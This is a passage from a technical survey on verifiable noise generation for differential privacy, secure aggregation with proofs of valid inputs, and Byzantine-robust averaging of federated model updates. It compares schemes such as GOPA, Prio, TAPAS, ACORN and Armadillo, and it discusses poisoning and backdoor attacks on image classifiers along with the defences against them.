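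Colluders gain more because ten of them who wait can open any subset of their numbers, and so choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 totals. If they belong to a coalition of 1,000 among 10,000 users, and each member's noise depends on the total, picking the best total shifts the average by about 0.006. That is as large as the typical error when everyone draws their noise honestly.

A better rule is to discard the draw and start again without the users who failed to open their commitments. If ten colluders let themselves be excluded this way, the coalition can force at most ten further draws, and it can't return to an earlier one. The expected shift is at most about 0.003. But if excluded users can rejoin under new names, they can keep forcing new draws until they get one they like.

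*Private Sampling with Identifiable Cheaters* (Sabater, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) warns about this bias from restarts. Unless participants stop taking part, its protocols either finish correctly or leave a record on the bulletin board that identifies a cheater. The paper relies on penalties to deter cheating, but acknowledges that they won't stop someone who is willing to be caught. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) discards the output if a participant leaves early and doesn't count this as a security breach, so a participant can still veto a result it dislikes.

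Cleve proved in 1986 that if half or more of the participants may be malicious, no coin-flipping protocol can guarantee both that it finishes and that the coin is unbiased.

### Random bits from a signature

*Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) avoids the joint draw. It starts from randomised response, a survey method from 1965. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no". When a share p of the population would truthfully say yes, a share 1/4 + p/2 will answer yes, so the surveyor can estimate p without knowing whose answers are true.

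A respondent can cheat by ignoring the coins. Someone whose true answer is no should say yes a quarter of the time. If they always say yes, they raise the estimate by an expected 1.5/n, which is more than the 1/n they could achieve by lying in a poll without noise.

In the verifiable version, the surveyor sends each respondent a challenge. The respondent signs it with a secret key and hashes the signature, and two bits of the hash serve as the coin flips. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signature is valid and that the respondent answered as the coin flips required. The proof can also tie the answer to a signed document such as a digital identity card. The surveyor can't predict the bits without the key, and the respondent supposedly can't choose them because the key existed before the challenge.

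A dishonest respondent can cheat at this last step. The implementation uses a signature scheme called EdDSA, in which the signer should derive a one-time number from the key and the message. However, a signature made with any other one-time number is also valid, and the proof checks only validity. The respondent can therefore sign the same challenge repeatedly until they get the coins they want. Forcing a yes takes about four attempts. A scheme that allows only one valid signature per message would prevent this.

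### From a uniform number to a bell curve

The seed y is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to M − 1, but the noise in GOPA must follow a bell curve. The user converts one to the other by treating the seed as a percentile. With M = 10, the seed 3 stands for the range from 30 to 40 per cent, whose midpoint is 35 per cent. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 35 per cent of the probability lies below −0.385, so the user multiplies −0.385 by 0.61 to get the noise. Before this scaling, seeds 0 and 9 give −1.64 and 1.64. With a million seeds, the values are much closer together and extend to 4.9 standard deviations either side of zero.

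In symbols, the noise x before scaling is the solution of

(2y + 1)/M − 1 = erf(x/√2),

where erf is the error function. The right-hand side is, for positive x, the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls between −x and x. The user can solve the equation privately with ordinary software. It then only has to prove that its x fits.

Commitments handle addition well, and zero-knowledge proofs can handle multiplication, but no finite combination of the two gives erf exactly. Sabater and colleagues (2022) therefore use the series

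erf(v) = (2/√π)·(v − v³/3 + v⁵/10 − v⁷/42 + …).

For the seed 3, v is −0.385/√2 = −0.272, and three terms are enough to give the required −0.300. Larger values need many more, and the user has to prove up to 35 terms to keep the error below one in a million. The user computes each term by multiplying the previous one by v² and dividing by a small number, and each division needs a range proof to show that the user rounded correctly.

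Rounding also matters because some of the terms are large. For noise of 3.9 standard deviations, individual terms reach about 69, although the sum is just below 1. Beyond 3.9 standard deviations, the user switches to a second series, which is accurate in the tails. The proof shows that one of the two series fits but hides which one, because knowing which would reveal whether the noise was extreme.

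The earlier estimate of 24,209 exponentiations for this proof assumed six decimal places throughout. According to the error analysis in Sabater and colleagues (2022), the intermediate steps need about fifteen, which raises the number of exponentiations to about 34,000. They also suggest making the error a million times smaller than the noise divided by the number of honest users. For 10,000 users, this would take about 74,000 exponentiations, or more than seven seconds at 10,000 per second.

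### Cheaper ways to reach the bell curve

Sabater and colleagues (2023) compare this series with four other methods. The simplest is to add up several uniform random numbers. The sum of twelve such numbers between 0 and 1, minus 6, has a standard deviation of 1 and roughly follows a bell curve. The proof needs little more than addition, but the precision improves slowly as the user adds more numbers.

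The polar method works better. The user draws two numbers V₁ and V₂ between −1 and 1 and keeps them only if α = V₁² + V₂² is at most 1. Multiplying both by √(−2 ln α / α) gives two independent bell-curve values. For example, 0.6 and −0.3 give α = 0.45 and a factor of 1.88, so the noises are 1.13 and −0.57. About one pair in five is rejected because α is above 1. The user reveals the rejected pairs, so they can't discard a valid pair because they dislike the noise it gives.

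The user computes the logarithm and the square root with CORDIC, an old method designed for simple hardware. It reaches the answer through a fixed series of small corrections, each using only additions and halvings. To prove that every correction went in the right direction, the user only has to show that the final remainder is close to zero, because a single correction in the wrong direction would leave it too large.

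A newer type of proof stays short because its length grows with the logarithm of the number of multiplications. Doubling that number adds only two group elements, or about 64 bytes.

With the polar method, a draw takes less than 0.36 seconds to prove and 0.075 seconds to check, and the proof is under 900 bytes. These times assume 30 microseconds per exponentiation on a laptop processor. Checking 10,000 users would take about twelve minutes. GOPA's original noise proofs need about 34,000 exponentiations each, so checking the same number of users at the same speed would take almost three hours, and the proofs would take up about 1.1 megabytes per user. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because it is much less precise than GOPA's target. Its mean squared error is under one in a million, so the percentiles can typically be off by up to 0.001. If even less precision is enough, adding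 up uniform numbers takes the least time and space, at under 0.01 seconds and 482 bytes for a mean squared error of 0.01.

The same tools can produce Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Its size is −s·ln(1 − u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and s sets the scale. A separate random draw gives its sign.

### Noise built from coin flips

Biswas and Cormode use the number of heads in many coin flips as noise, which avoids logarithms and error functions. In their setting, one or more servers publish a count, such as the number of people who answered yes. For each flip, the server commits to a secret bit and proves that the bit is 0 or 1. The server and the verifier then draw a public random bit together, and if it is 1, the secret bit is reversed.

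| | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's secret bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the true count is 50, the server publishes 53. Four flips give two heads on average, so readers subtract 2 and get 51. The server would have gained nothing by committing to four ones, because the public coins make every result fair.

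Anyone can turn a commitment to a bit into a commitment to the reversed bit without opening it. The verifier does this wherever the public coin shows 1, multiplies all the commitments together and compares the product with the published total.

The number of flips is 100·ln(2/δ)/ε², which grows quickly as privacy improves. For ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a hundred million, it is about 191,000. In a test with a million inputs and 262,144 flips, making the proofs took 6.6 seconds, checking them 6.7 seconds and drawing the public coins 5.0 seconds, not counting network delays. Biswas and Cormode state that this many flips corresponds to ε = 0.88, but their own formula gives about 0.05, which is much stronger privacy.

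They also prove that no such scheme with a fixed number of rounds can protect both sides against unlimited computing power. Either a server with enough power could fake its noise, which is the type of risk GOPA allows, or a verifier with enough power could learn something about the data.

Sun and He need far fewer coins because they build the noise one binary digit at a time. They draw two random whole numbers, with larger numbers less likely, and subtract one from the other to get a whole-number version of Laplace noise. The digits of each number are independent. For ε = 0.1 and a count that one person can change by at most 1, the digit worth 1 is set with probability 0.475, the digit worth 16 with probability 0.168 and the digit worth 64 with probability 0.0017. By their stopping rule, eight digits are enough for a δ of one in a hundred million. Each digit takes several fair coins to get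 its probability right, for a total of at most a few hundred.

These coins are generated from a seed, which is the sum of a secret number from the server and a public one from the verifier. In tests, a server could prove that its noise was drawn honestly between 50 and about 4 million times faster than with the binomial method, although Sun and He estimated the times for the slowest binomial cases instead of measuring them. The gains were largest at small ε. Accuracy was almost the same as with ideal Laplace noise.

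The verifier draws the public number alone, so nobody can bias it by refusing to open a commitment. But the scheme assumes an honest-but-curious verifier, such as an outside auditor. If the verifier secretly helped a server, the two could choose the noise. In a group of peers who may all be malicious, the peers would still need to draw the number jointly.

In 2026, Sun and He found that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a privacy library, weakening the protection by any amount while the output looks normal to everyone else. They recommend proofs of correct execution as a defence. Such proofs expose a program that uses the wrong noise, but not one that picks secret numbers the attacker can predict, because the noise still has the right distribution.

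### Which noise suits a large group

| Scheme | Who draws the noise | Who checks | Main assumptions | Running time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOPA, Sabater and colleagues (2022) | Each user | Anyone who reads the board | One honest user in the public draw; hard discrete logarithms | About 3.4 s to prove (estimate) | About 1.1 MB (estimate) |
| Polar method, Sabater and colleagues (2023) | One user per draw | Anyone who reads the board | The same, and a secure hash function | Under 0.36 s to prove, 0.075 s to check | Under 900 bytes |
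| Coin flips, Biswas and Cormode | Each server | A public verifier | One honest party in the public draw; hard discrete logarithms | 6.6 s to prove, 6.7 s to check, 5.0 s for public coins | Grows with the number of flips |
| Polling, Munilla Garrido and colleagues | Each respondent | The surveyor | Key older than the challenge; one signature per challenge; setup secrets stay safe | 0.14 to 2.2 s to prove, 0.8 s to check | Short, whatever the computation |
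| Digit by digit, Sun and He | Each server | The data analyst | Honest-but-curious verifier | 50 to 4 million times faster to prove than coin flips | Constant |

The polling times are for respondents adding noise to their age, which is a harder task than adding noise to a yes-or-no answer. The shorter proving time is for optimised software. The surveyor creates the keys for these proofs. Anyone who learns the secrets left over from that step can forge a proof but cannot read anyone's answers.

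For a single server that publishes a count, digit-by-digit Laplace noise looks best. At ε = 0.1 its standard deviation is about 14, compared with 61 for Gaussian noise and 219 for coin flips at a δ of one in a hundred million.

The order changes when 10,000 users each have to add their own noise. In Sun and He's scheme, every server adds the full amount of noise. If 10,000 users did so, the error in the average would be about 0.14, no better than with local differential privacy. Gaussian noise can be split among users because the sum of many small Gaussian noises is also Gaussian, which lets GOPA reach an error of about 0.006.

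Users can also split the coin flips among themselves. If they are only counting yes answers and secure aggregation hides everything except the total, each user could contribute 19 flips, or 38 if only half the users are honest. Proving 38 hidden bits takes fewer than 200 exponentiations, far fewer than any of the Gaussian proofs. With 19 flips each, the error in the average would be about 0.022, between three and four times GOPA's.

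As a third option, the group can draw a single noise term that nobody knows. In the hidden draws that Sabater and colleagues (2023) propose, each participant holds only a random-looking share of the noise, and the shares add up to the noise. Colluders then have no noise of their own to subtract, so the group needs only as much noise as a trusted curator would add. However, the participants have to compute the logarithm jointly on their shares, which takes much more work and communication than having one user compute it and prove the result.

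## Checking hidden inputs in secure aggregation

At the speed assumed earlier, GOPA's proofs for a model update with a million entries would take each user about a month. Systems that average such long vectors usually use secure aggregation through a server, which in its basic form does not check the users' inputs.

### How one bad vector spoils the sum

Suppose A, B and C hold whole numbers between 0 and 100 and do all sums modulo 1,000, so that 1,019 becomes 19 and −136 becomes 864.

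| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private value | 20 | 90 | 40 | 150 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +731 | −731 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +268 | | −268 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +505 | −505 | 0 |
| Number sent if all are honest | 19 | 864 | 267 | 150 |
| Number sent if C adds 100 | 19 | 864 | 367 | 250 |

C's cheating raises the average from 50 to about 83. The server can't detect this, because an honest C is exactly as likely to send 367 as 267.

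Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that the original secure aggregation protocol guarantees privacy but not correctness. A user who gives inconsistent information about its masks can make the server end up with any result. Unmasking the vectors one by one would identify the culprit but also expose everyone else's data.

The server therefore needs to know that the masks cancel and that each hidden vector is valid. In federated learning, "valid" usually means that the vector isn't too large. The limit can apply to the largest entry (the L∞ norm) or to the vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm). The vector (3, 4) has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5. In a survey where everyone picks one of many answers, a valid vector has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

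### Splitting each input between two servers

Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh published in 2017, uses two or more servers and no masks. Each user splits its input into random-looking shares that add up to the input. For example, a user with the value 1 could send 38 to one server and 64 to the other, because they add up to 1 modulo 101. Each server adds up the shares it receives from users, and the servers' totals add up to the sum of all the inputs.

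The servers also have to check each input without putting its shares together. Suppose a user answers two questions with 0 or 1. An answer x is valid exactly when x·(x − 1) = 0. Servers can add shares on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two shared numbers, which would be slow for thousands of answers. Prio's proof reduces all these multiplications to one:

1. The user finds a function f that passes through its answers, so that f(1) is the first answer and f(2) the second. It also computes g = f − 1 and the product h = f·g.
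2. It sends each server a share of the answers and a share of h.
3. The servers check that h(1) and h(2) are both 0.
4. They pick a random point t and check that h(t) = f(t)·g(t).

With the answers 1 and 0, f(t) = 2 − t, g(t) = 1 − t and h(t) = t² − 3t + 2. At t = 5, f is −3, g is −4 and h is 12, so the check succeeds. A cheater who enters 1 and 3 has f(t) = 2t − 1 and g(t) = 2t − 2, whose product at t = 2 is 6. To pass step 3, the cheater has to send a different h, which can match the true product at no more than two points. A t chosen at random from 101 values exposes the mismatch at least 98 per cent of the time, and almost always when the numbers are of realistic size. The full version adds random points to f and g so that the check reveals nothing about the answers.

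All this depends on the servers not colluding, because together they can reconstruct every input. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) also rates Prio as secure only if the servers follow the protocol. A server could, for instance, add any amount to its own total. The paper reports, citing a 2022 draft, that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is considering Prio for standardisation. It also cites a 2020 account of using Prio to collect usage data from the Firefox browser.

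In Prio+ (2022), users split each number bit by bit. An eight-bit number can't exceed 255, so users don't need to prove that their numbers are in range, but the servers have to convert the bits into shares that they can add. Elsa (2023) keeps honest users' inputs private even from a malicious server. But if a check fails, the honest server can't tell whether the user sent bad data or the other server lied about the result, so a malicious server can block honest users without anyone being able to prove it.

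### Giving the second server only a key

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's own scheme, TAPAS, sends the long vector to only one server. It uses an encryption method based on lattice problems, which researchers expect to remain hard even for quantum computers. To encrypt a value x, a user computes

y = A·s + e + Δ·x,

where A is public, s is the user's secret key, e is a small random error and Δ is a fixed scale. With A = 57 and Δ = 100, three users might do this as follows:

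| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value x | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Key s | 12 | 40 | 31 | 83 |
| Error e | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Encrypted value y | 985 | 2,778 | 1,969 | 5,732 |

Anyone who knows the sum of the keys can subtract 57 × 83 = 4,731 from 5,732 to get 1,001. Rounding this to the nearest hundred and dividing by 100 gives 10, the sum of the values. In practice, A is a large table of numbers, and one short key can hide a vector with millions of entries. Each user sends their encrypted vector to the first server and their key to the second, which returns only the sum of the keys.

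Users also prove that they encrypted their vector correctly and that it isn't too large. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou timed the scheme for 100 users with 262,144 entries each, on a rented cloud computer:

| Scheme | Each user | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 73.4 s | 15.0 s | 16.7 s |
| Elsa | 13.8 s | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
| TAPAS | 0.8 s | 10.2 s | 0.5 s |

TAPAS is this fast partly because its lattice proofs enforce only a looser limit than the one honest users follow. The gap between the two limits grows with the square root of the length of the blocks the user divides the vector into, so a cheater can send a vector well above the intended limit. A slower version of TAPAS, which uses the same kind of commitments as GOPA, enforces the limit exactly.

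TAPAS can also identify a lying server. Users sign what they send to each server, and before the servers exchange any data, both sign a list of the users whose messages they have. If a check fails later, the servers compare the signed messages. Two validly signed messages that contradict each other prove that the user cheated. If a server can't produce a message it said it had, or if the messages agree, the server that raised the alarm is to blame. But the user's two messages together contain the encrypted vector and its key, so a server that doesn't mind being caught could raise a false alarm to read an honest user's data.

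### One server and proofs about whole vectors

Using two servers helps only if they are independent. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Armadillo* that a company running both servers can rarely guarantee their independence, and that outside servers add cost and risk. Federated learning has mostly used a single server, so users have to prove to that server that their hidden vectors are valid.

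In RoFL, each user commits to every entry w of its vector with two numbers, g^w · h^r and g^r, where r is the sum of the user's masks for that entry. To check the masks, the server multiplies the second numbers from all users and compares the product with g raised to the total mask it has recovered. If they differ, some mask is wrong. Each user also proves that every entry is in range or, for an L2 limit, that the sum of the squared entries is small enough.

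The drawback is that a user has to send about 51 megabytes for a vector of 262,000 entries, 48 times as much as without protection. To reduce the work, the server can wait until everyone has committed and then check only a random part of each vector. If it checks a tenth of the entries, the chance of missing them all is about 0.003 per cent when 100 entries are oversized, but 90 per cent when only one is. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) warn in *ACORN* that one or a few very large entries can be enough to corrupt a model. With an L2 limit, the server has to check every entry, because one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around to a small number.

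In EIFFeL (Chowdhury et al., 2022), the users do the job of Prio's servers. EIFFeL supports many kinds of checks and can remove cheaters, but the amount of data per user grows with the square of the number of users. With 100 users and a vector of only 10,000 entries, each user needs 94 megabytes of communication, compared with 31 kilobytes for sending the vector openly.

ACORN avoids separate commitments for each entry. It uses a different public base for each position in the vector, so the commitment to the entries x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is

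h^r · g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂ · g₃^x₃ · …

This takes only 32 bytes, whatever the length of the vector. The checks then work as follows:

1. Each user sends its masked vector, a commitment to the vector itself and a commitment to its combined masks.
2. It proves that the masked vector is the sum of the two committed ones and that every entry is in range.
3. The users help the server to recover the total of all the masks, including any repairs for users who have dropped out.
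4. The users jointly prove that their committed masks add up to this total.

ACORN's range proofs use squares, while GOPA's use bits. To show that x lies between 0 and 7, the user shows that 4x(7 − x) + 1 is a sum of three squares. For x = 5 this is 41 = 6² + 2² + 1². For x = 9 it is −71, which can't be a sum of squares. A single proof covers all the entries in the vector, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. By Bell and colleagues' formula, the proof takes about 1.5 kilobytes for 262,144 entries.

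On an ordinary laptop, a user can prove in less than 80 seconds that 250,000 entries are within a 16-bit range, or that a vector of a million zeros and ones contains the permitted number of ones. A smartphone took about three times as long. With 500 users and 262,144 entries each, the server needed about 143 seconds. The checks increase communication by about 10% compared with secure aggregation without them.

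How much the range checks slow down training depends on the model. When Bell and colleagues trained a text model with 818,000 parameters, each round took a user about 285 seconds without the checks and 510 with them. For an image model with 62,000 parameters, the time rose twentyfold, from 0.9 to 18 seconds, because the training itself was so fast.

### Stopping the round or removing the cheater

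ACORN-detect, the version of ACORN that Bell and colleagues tested, stops if any proof fails. A failed range proof identifies the user who sent it. If the joint proof about the masks fails, it shows only that someone used a wrong mask, so the server can't identify which user to exclude from the next attempt.

A few cheaters can therefore prevent the group from getting any result. If the server picks 500 users at random from a population in which 1 per cent will cheat, the probability that a round includes no cheater is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so it would take about 150 attempts on average to complete one round. For this reason, Su and colleagues (2025) aim not only to detect cheating but also to ensure that an attacker can't stop honest participants from receiving a result and that the result includes all honest inputs.

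ACORN-robust removes cheaters and continues. Each pair of partners must post identical commitments to the mask they share. If the commitments differ and one partner is honest, the server can identify the other and remove it. Two colluding partners could agree on a false commitment, so users must commit to their secret random numbers before they learn who their partners are. The server removes cheaters over several rounds, and according to Ma and colleagues, this takes more than ten rounds for 1,000 users. In each round the server has to wait for slow phones, which can take longer than the computation. Bell and colleagues did not time ACORN-robust.

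Armadillo needs only three rounds. It uses the same kind of encryption as TAPAS but replaces the second server with a committee of randomly chosen users. Each user encrypts its vector with a short key and splits the key among the committee, so that only a large enough part of the committee can reconstruct it. The user also proves that the vector is in range and that the key it split is the one it used for encryption. The server leaves out anyone whose proof fails. The committee then helps the server recover the sum of the remaining users' keys, which decrypts only the sum of those users' vectors. Ma and colleagues report that Armadillo computes a sum up to seven times faster than ACORN-robust.

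Malicious users can then affect the sum only by entering false values within the permitted range. This guarantee holds as long as cheaters and dropouts together make up less than a third of the users and less than a third of the committee.

The figures in the following comparison are for about 262,000 entries unless stated otherwise. The times come from different computers, so small differences mean little.

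| Scheme | Rounds with users | Cost per user | Cheating users it can tolerate | What happens to a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | One upload | 73 s | Any number, if the servers are honest | The servers leave out the input |
| TAPAS | One upload | 0.8 s | Any number, if the servers don't collude | The servers leave out the input |
| EIFFeL | 4 | 94 MB for 10,000 entries and 100 users | A fixed share | The group removes the input |
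| RoFL | 6 | Over 51 MB | None that use wrong masks | The server drops oversized vectors, but stops if masks don't cancel |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | 76 s, about 1 MB | None | The server stops |
| ACORN-robust | 6, plus more as the group grows | 1.4 MB if up to 5 per cent cheat and 5 per cent drop out; 14 MB if up to a third do each | A share fixed in advance | The server removes the input |
| Armadillo | 3 | Computation similar to ACORN-robust | Less than a third, including dropouts | The server removes the input |

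Among single-server protocols, Armadillo best combines few rounds with protection against disruption. Both Armadillo and ACORN-robust assume an honest-but-curious server. RoFL and ACORN-detect are claimed to protect users' data even from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues argue that the security proofs for such claims fail once the protocol includes input checks, unless the commitments have special properties.

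A dishonest server could also announce a false sum. Publicly verifiable summation schemes such as mPVAS let others check that the server added the inputs correctly. They do not address poisoned inputs, so a correct sum of harmful vectors passes the check.

### Which poisoning attacks a norm bound stops

Limiting the size of each update helps only if harmful updates have to be large. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with backdoors, which make a model misclassify certain inputs but work normally on all others. They trained one model to recognise handwritten digits, with 30 users per round, and another to classify photographs, with 40 users per round.

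Without a limit on update size, one malicious user could insert a backdoor in a single round. Averaging over 30 users divides each update by 30, so the attacker multiplied its update by 30 to compensate. For the photographs, it multiplied by 100. Limiting each update's L2 norm to 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs prevented the attack, even when the attacker adapted its update to the limit.

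The limit also worked against an attacker who took part in every round and targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars. Without a limit, the model misclassified more than 95 per cent of the targeted digits and more than 80 per cent of the targeted photographs. An L2 limit of 1 for the digits and 5 for the photographs stopped the attack with hardly any loss of accuracy on other inputs.

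For rare inputs, the limit still stopped attackers who took part in only one round, but not those who took part in every round. One attack taught the model to read European-style sevens as ones, and another taught it to classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. When the attackers took part in every round, the backdoor worked on half of the targeted digits after 75 rounds and on half of the targeted planes after 500. Honest users have few such examples in their data, so their updates rarely correct the error. Attackers can also turn common inputs into rare ones by adding a small pattern of pixels.

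A larger share of attackers weakens the protection for common inputs too. For digits, the attack hardly ever worked when up to 6.6 per cent of the users in each round were malicious, but it worked more than half the time when 26.7 per cent were. With that many attackers, manipulating the updates adds little, because ordinary training on mislabelled data is almost as effective.

If the limit on update size is too loose, attackers can scale up their updates, and if it is too tight, honest users have to shrink theirs so much that the model learns slowly. Honest updates also become smaller as training progresses. Lycklama and colleagues suggest asking users for the size of their updates and setting the limit at 1.5 times the median. Users could lie, but the median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half of them do.

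These results support using a norm bound in systems with many users. Someone who controls a few phones among hundreds of thousands may well be picked for one round but is unlikely to be picked repeatedly. The protection is much weaker when a small group of hospitals trains a model together, because the same members take part in every round.

### Checks that look at more than size

*ByzSFL* (2025) argues that checking only an update's norm isn't enough, because the best defences against poisoning also use more complex tests, such as cosine similarity. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. An update of normal size that points the opposite way from the others would pass a norm check but fail a cosine similarity check.

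In *LZKSA*, Lu and Lu (2025) propose lattice-based proofs for norms and cosine similarity. They report that a user can prove an L∞ limit for an image model in 0.02 seconds, compared with 78.7 seconds for ACORN. But Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou found that the proofs are unsound and can reveal the user's data.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's counterexample to LZKSA is easy to check. Suppose the limit is 10 and a cheater enters 11. The user multiplies the entry by a challenge, here also 11, and adds a number that is supposed to be random. The server accepts any result up to (11 + 1) × 10 = 120. Since 11 × 11 = 121, the cheater chooses −1 as the random number, gets 120 and passes. A larger entry can pass in the same way with a more negative number. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou have a competing scheme, but their arithmetic is correct, and LZKSA's speed is of little use if cheaters can pass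 its checks.

*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) avoids zero-knowledge proofs. Each user adds a single mask of limited size to their update, and several aggregators check the length of the masked vector directly. Since the mask is small, a very large masked vector must contain a very large update. This method resisted the poisoning attacks tested, even when half of the updates were malicious.

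The small masks make the check possible but weaken privacy. If a mask is at most a tenth as long as the vector it hides, the aggregators see every update to within about 10 per cent. A full-size mask, as in ordinary secure aggregation, would hide the update completely, but the aggregators could not check the update's length in this way.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) checks how an update affects the model. Users split their updates and some of their private data among several computing nodes. The nodes jointly calculate how accurate one user's model is on other users' data, without seeing the model or the data, and use the result to set the update's weight. Under attacks designed to get around the defence, SLVR was up to 50 per cent better than earlier methods on a standard set of photographs. It also worked better when the data changed during training, because users can keep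 supplying fresh test data.

SLVR requires a majority of the nodes to be honest. Depending on the protocol, malicious nodes may still be able to stop the computation, but they can't falsify its result. Cheating users can also supply misleading test data, so Choi and colleagues assume that only a small share of users, such as 10 per cent, are malicious.

### Cheaters who return under a new name

A lasting ban is hard to enforce when users are anonymous and receive a new credential for every round. *WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) extends ACORN so that the server can ban such users without learning who they are.

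An issuer first registers each user under a single identity. In every round, the user proves in zero knowledge that its new credential belongs to a registered identity and that this identity isn't on the blacklist. WhiteCloak adds a proof that identifies the credential behind a wrong mask, which ACORN-detect can't do. To allow for mistakes, the server can wait for several violations before banning a user, and bans can expire.

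In the test with the large text model, ACORN needed 1.77 seconds and about 36 kilobytes more with WhiteCloak than without it. WhiteCloak assumes that the server follows the protocol, because a malicious server could blacklist honest users. To guard against this, Lu and colleagues suggest that the issuer, the server and the users keep a joint record of every check. Users could then audit the record if they think a ban was unfair.

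## Averaging model updates from untrusted peers

A group that trains a model computes an average in every round, often for thousands of rounds, whereas a group that surveys incomes computes only one. Each training round starts from the previous result, so a cheater can push the model slightly in the same direction every time. Training on public data gives honest peers a defence, because anyone can redo another peer's calculation and compare the results.

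### Small pushes that add up

Suppose 100 peers each compute an update to one parameter of a model. Honest updates vary randomly around the right value, with a standard deviation of 1. Ten cheaters each add 1 to theirs. None of their updates looks unusual, and together they raise the average by only 0.1, which is no more than its ordinary random error. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the random errors largely cancel and typically total about 3, while the cheaters' additions raise the total by 100.

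In real training the honest updates start to pull back as the model moves away from its best setting, so it settles where the two forces balance. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no method can rule out a lasting error if it ignores which peer sent what in earlier rounds. For some training problems, the loss (the model's error on its data) stays above its minimum by at least an amount proportional to

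δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of cheaters, σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. If the loss is almost flat there, the error can become very large.

The proposed remedy is momentum, in which each peer sends a running average of its updates, for example nine-tenths of the previous average plus one-tenth of the new update. With these weights, the standard deviation of the honest peers' numbers in the example falls from 1 to about 0.23. A constant push of 1 now stands out, so the cheaters have to cut it to about 0.23 to stay hidden. The remedy works only if the same peers cheat throughout. If a different set of peers could cheat in each round, no method would reach the minimum, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

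### Trimmed averages

Momentum makes a push easier to see, but the group still needs a way to limit it. A simple one is to leave out the most extreme numbers without asking who sent them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse the trimmed average, which drops the largest and smallest share β of the m numbers and averages the rest:

trimmed average = (sum of the remaining numbers)/((1 − 2β)·m).

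For a vector, the group does this separately for each entry. The share β must be at least as large as the share of cheaters and less than one half, because at one half nothing would remain.

Suppose eight honest peers send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.30, and two cheaters each send 50. The plain average is 10.24. With β = 0.2, the group drops both 50s and the two smallest honest numbers. The remaining six average 0.35, so trimming reduces the cheaters' influence but doesn't remove it. They would have got the same result by sending 0.5 each.

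If each of m machines holds n data points and a share α of the machines cheat, the error of a model trained this way is of the order

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

The second term is the usual sampling error. With 100 machines holding 100 data points each, if 10 per cent of the machines cheat, the total error is roughly twice the sampling error, apart from constant factors. For strongly convex problems, where the loss has a single well-defined minimum, Yin and colleagues prove that no other method does fundamentally better.

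Trimming can also discard honest numbers, because some of them are extreme. In a health survey of 100 people, 10 of whom have some illness, trimming 10 per cent from each end removes every sick person and gives an average of 0. Median-based rules, which use only the middle of the distribution, have a similar weakness. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, a gap that remains however many honest numbers the group collects. In a test without any attackers, half the training images of handwritten digits showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Models trained with median-based rules learned to recognise only the two most common of the ten digits.

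### Clipped gossip

Clipping shrinks an extreme contribution instead of discarding it. In the gossip version from He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, each user measures how far its neighbours' values are from its own and shortens any difference larger than a threshold τ. User i, who gives weight W_ij to neighbour j, then moves to

new x_i = Σ_j W_ij · (x_i + clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)), where clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖).

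For example, A holds 0.30 and its neighbours send 0.50 and 9.00. A gives each neighbour a weight of a quarter and sets τ at 0.50. The differences are 0.20 and 8.70, and A shortens the second to 0.50. A then moves to 0.30 + (0.20 + 0.50)/4 = 0.475. With ordinary gossip, it would have moved to 2.525. The second neighbour can't move A by more than 0.125 in one step, however large a number it sends.

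An honest outlier still has some influence under this rule, and its information can still spread over many steps. Two honest neighbours with the same threshold move towards each other by equal amounts, so their sum doesn't change. If their thresholds differ, the sum can change, which makes the average slightly wrong even if nobody cheats.

He and colleagues tested this without attackers, on two tightly connected groups of peers joined by a single link. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. Trimmed averages and two other defences reached only 50 per cent accuracy, because the peer at each end of the link discarded the other group's update, which differed from the many it received from its own group. Clipped gossip learned as quickly as ordinary averaging.

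### How many cheaters a network can tolerate

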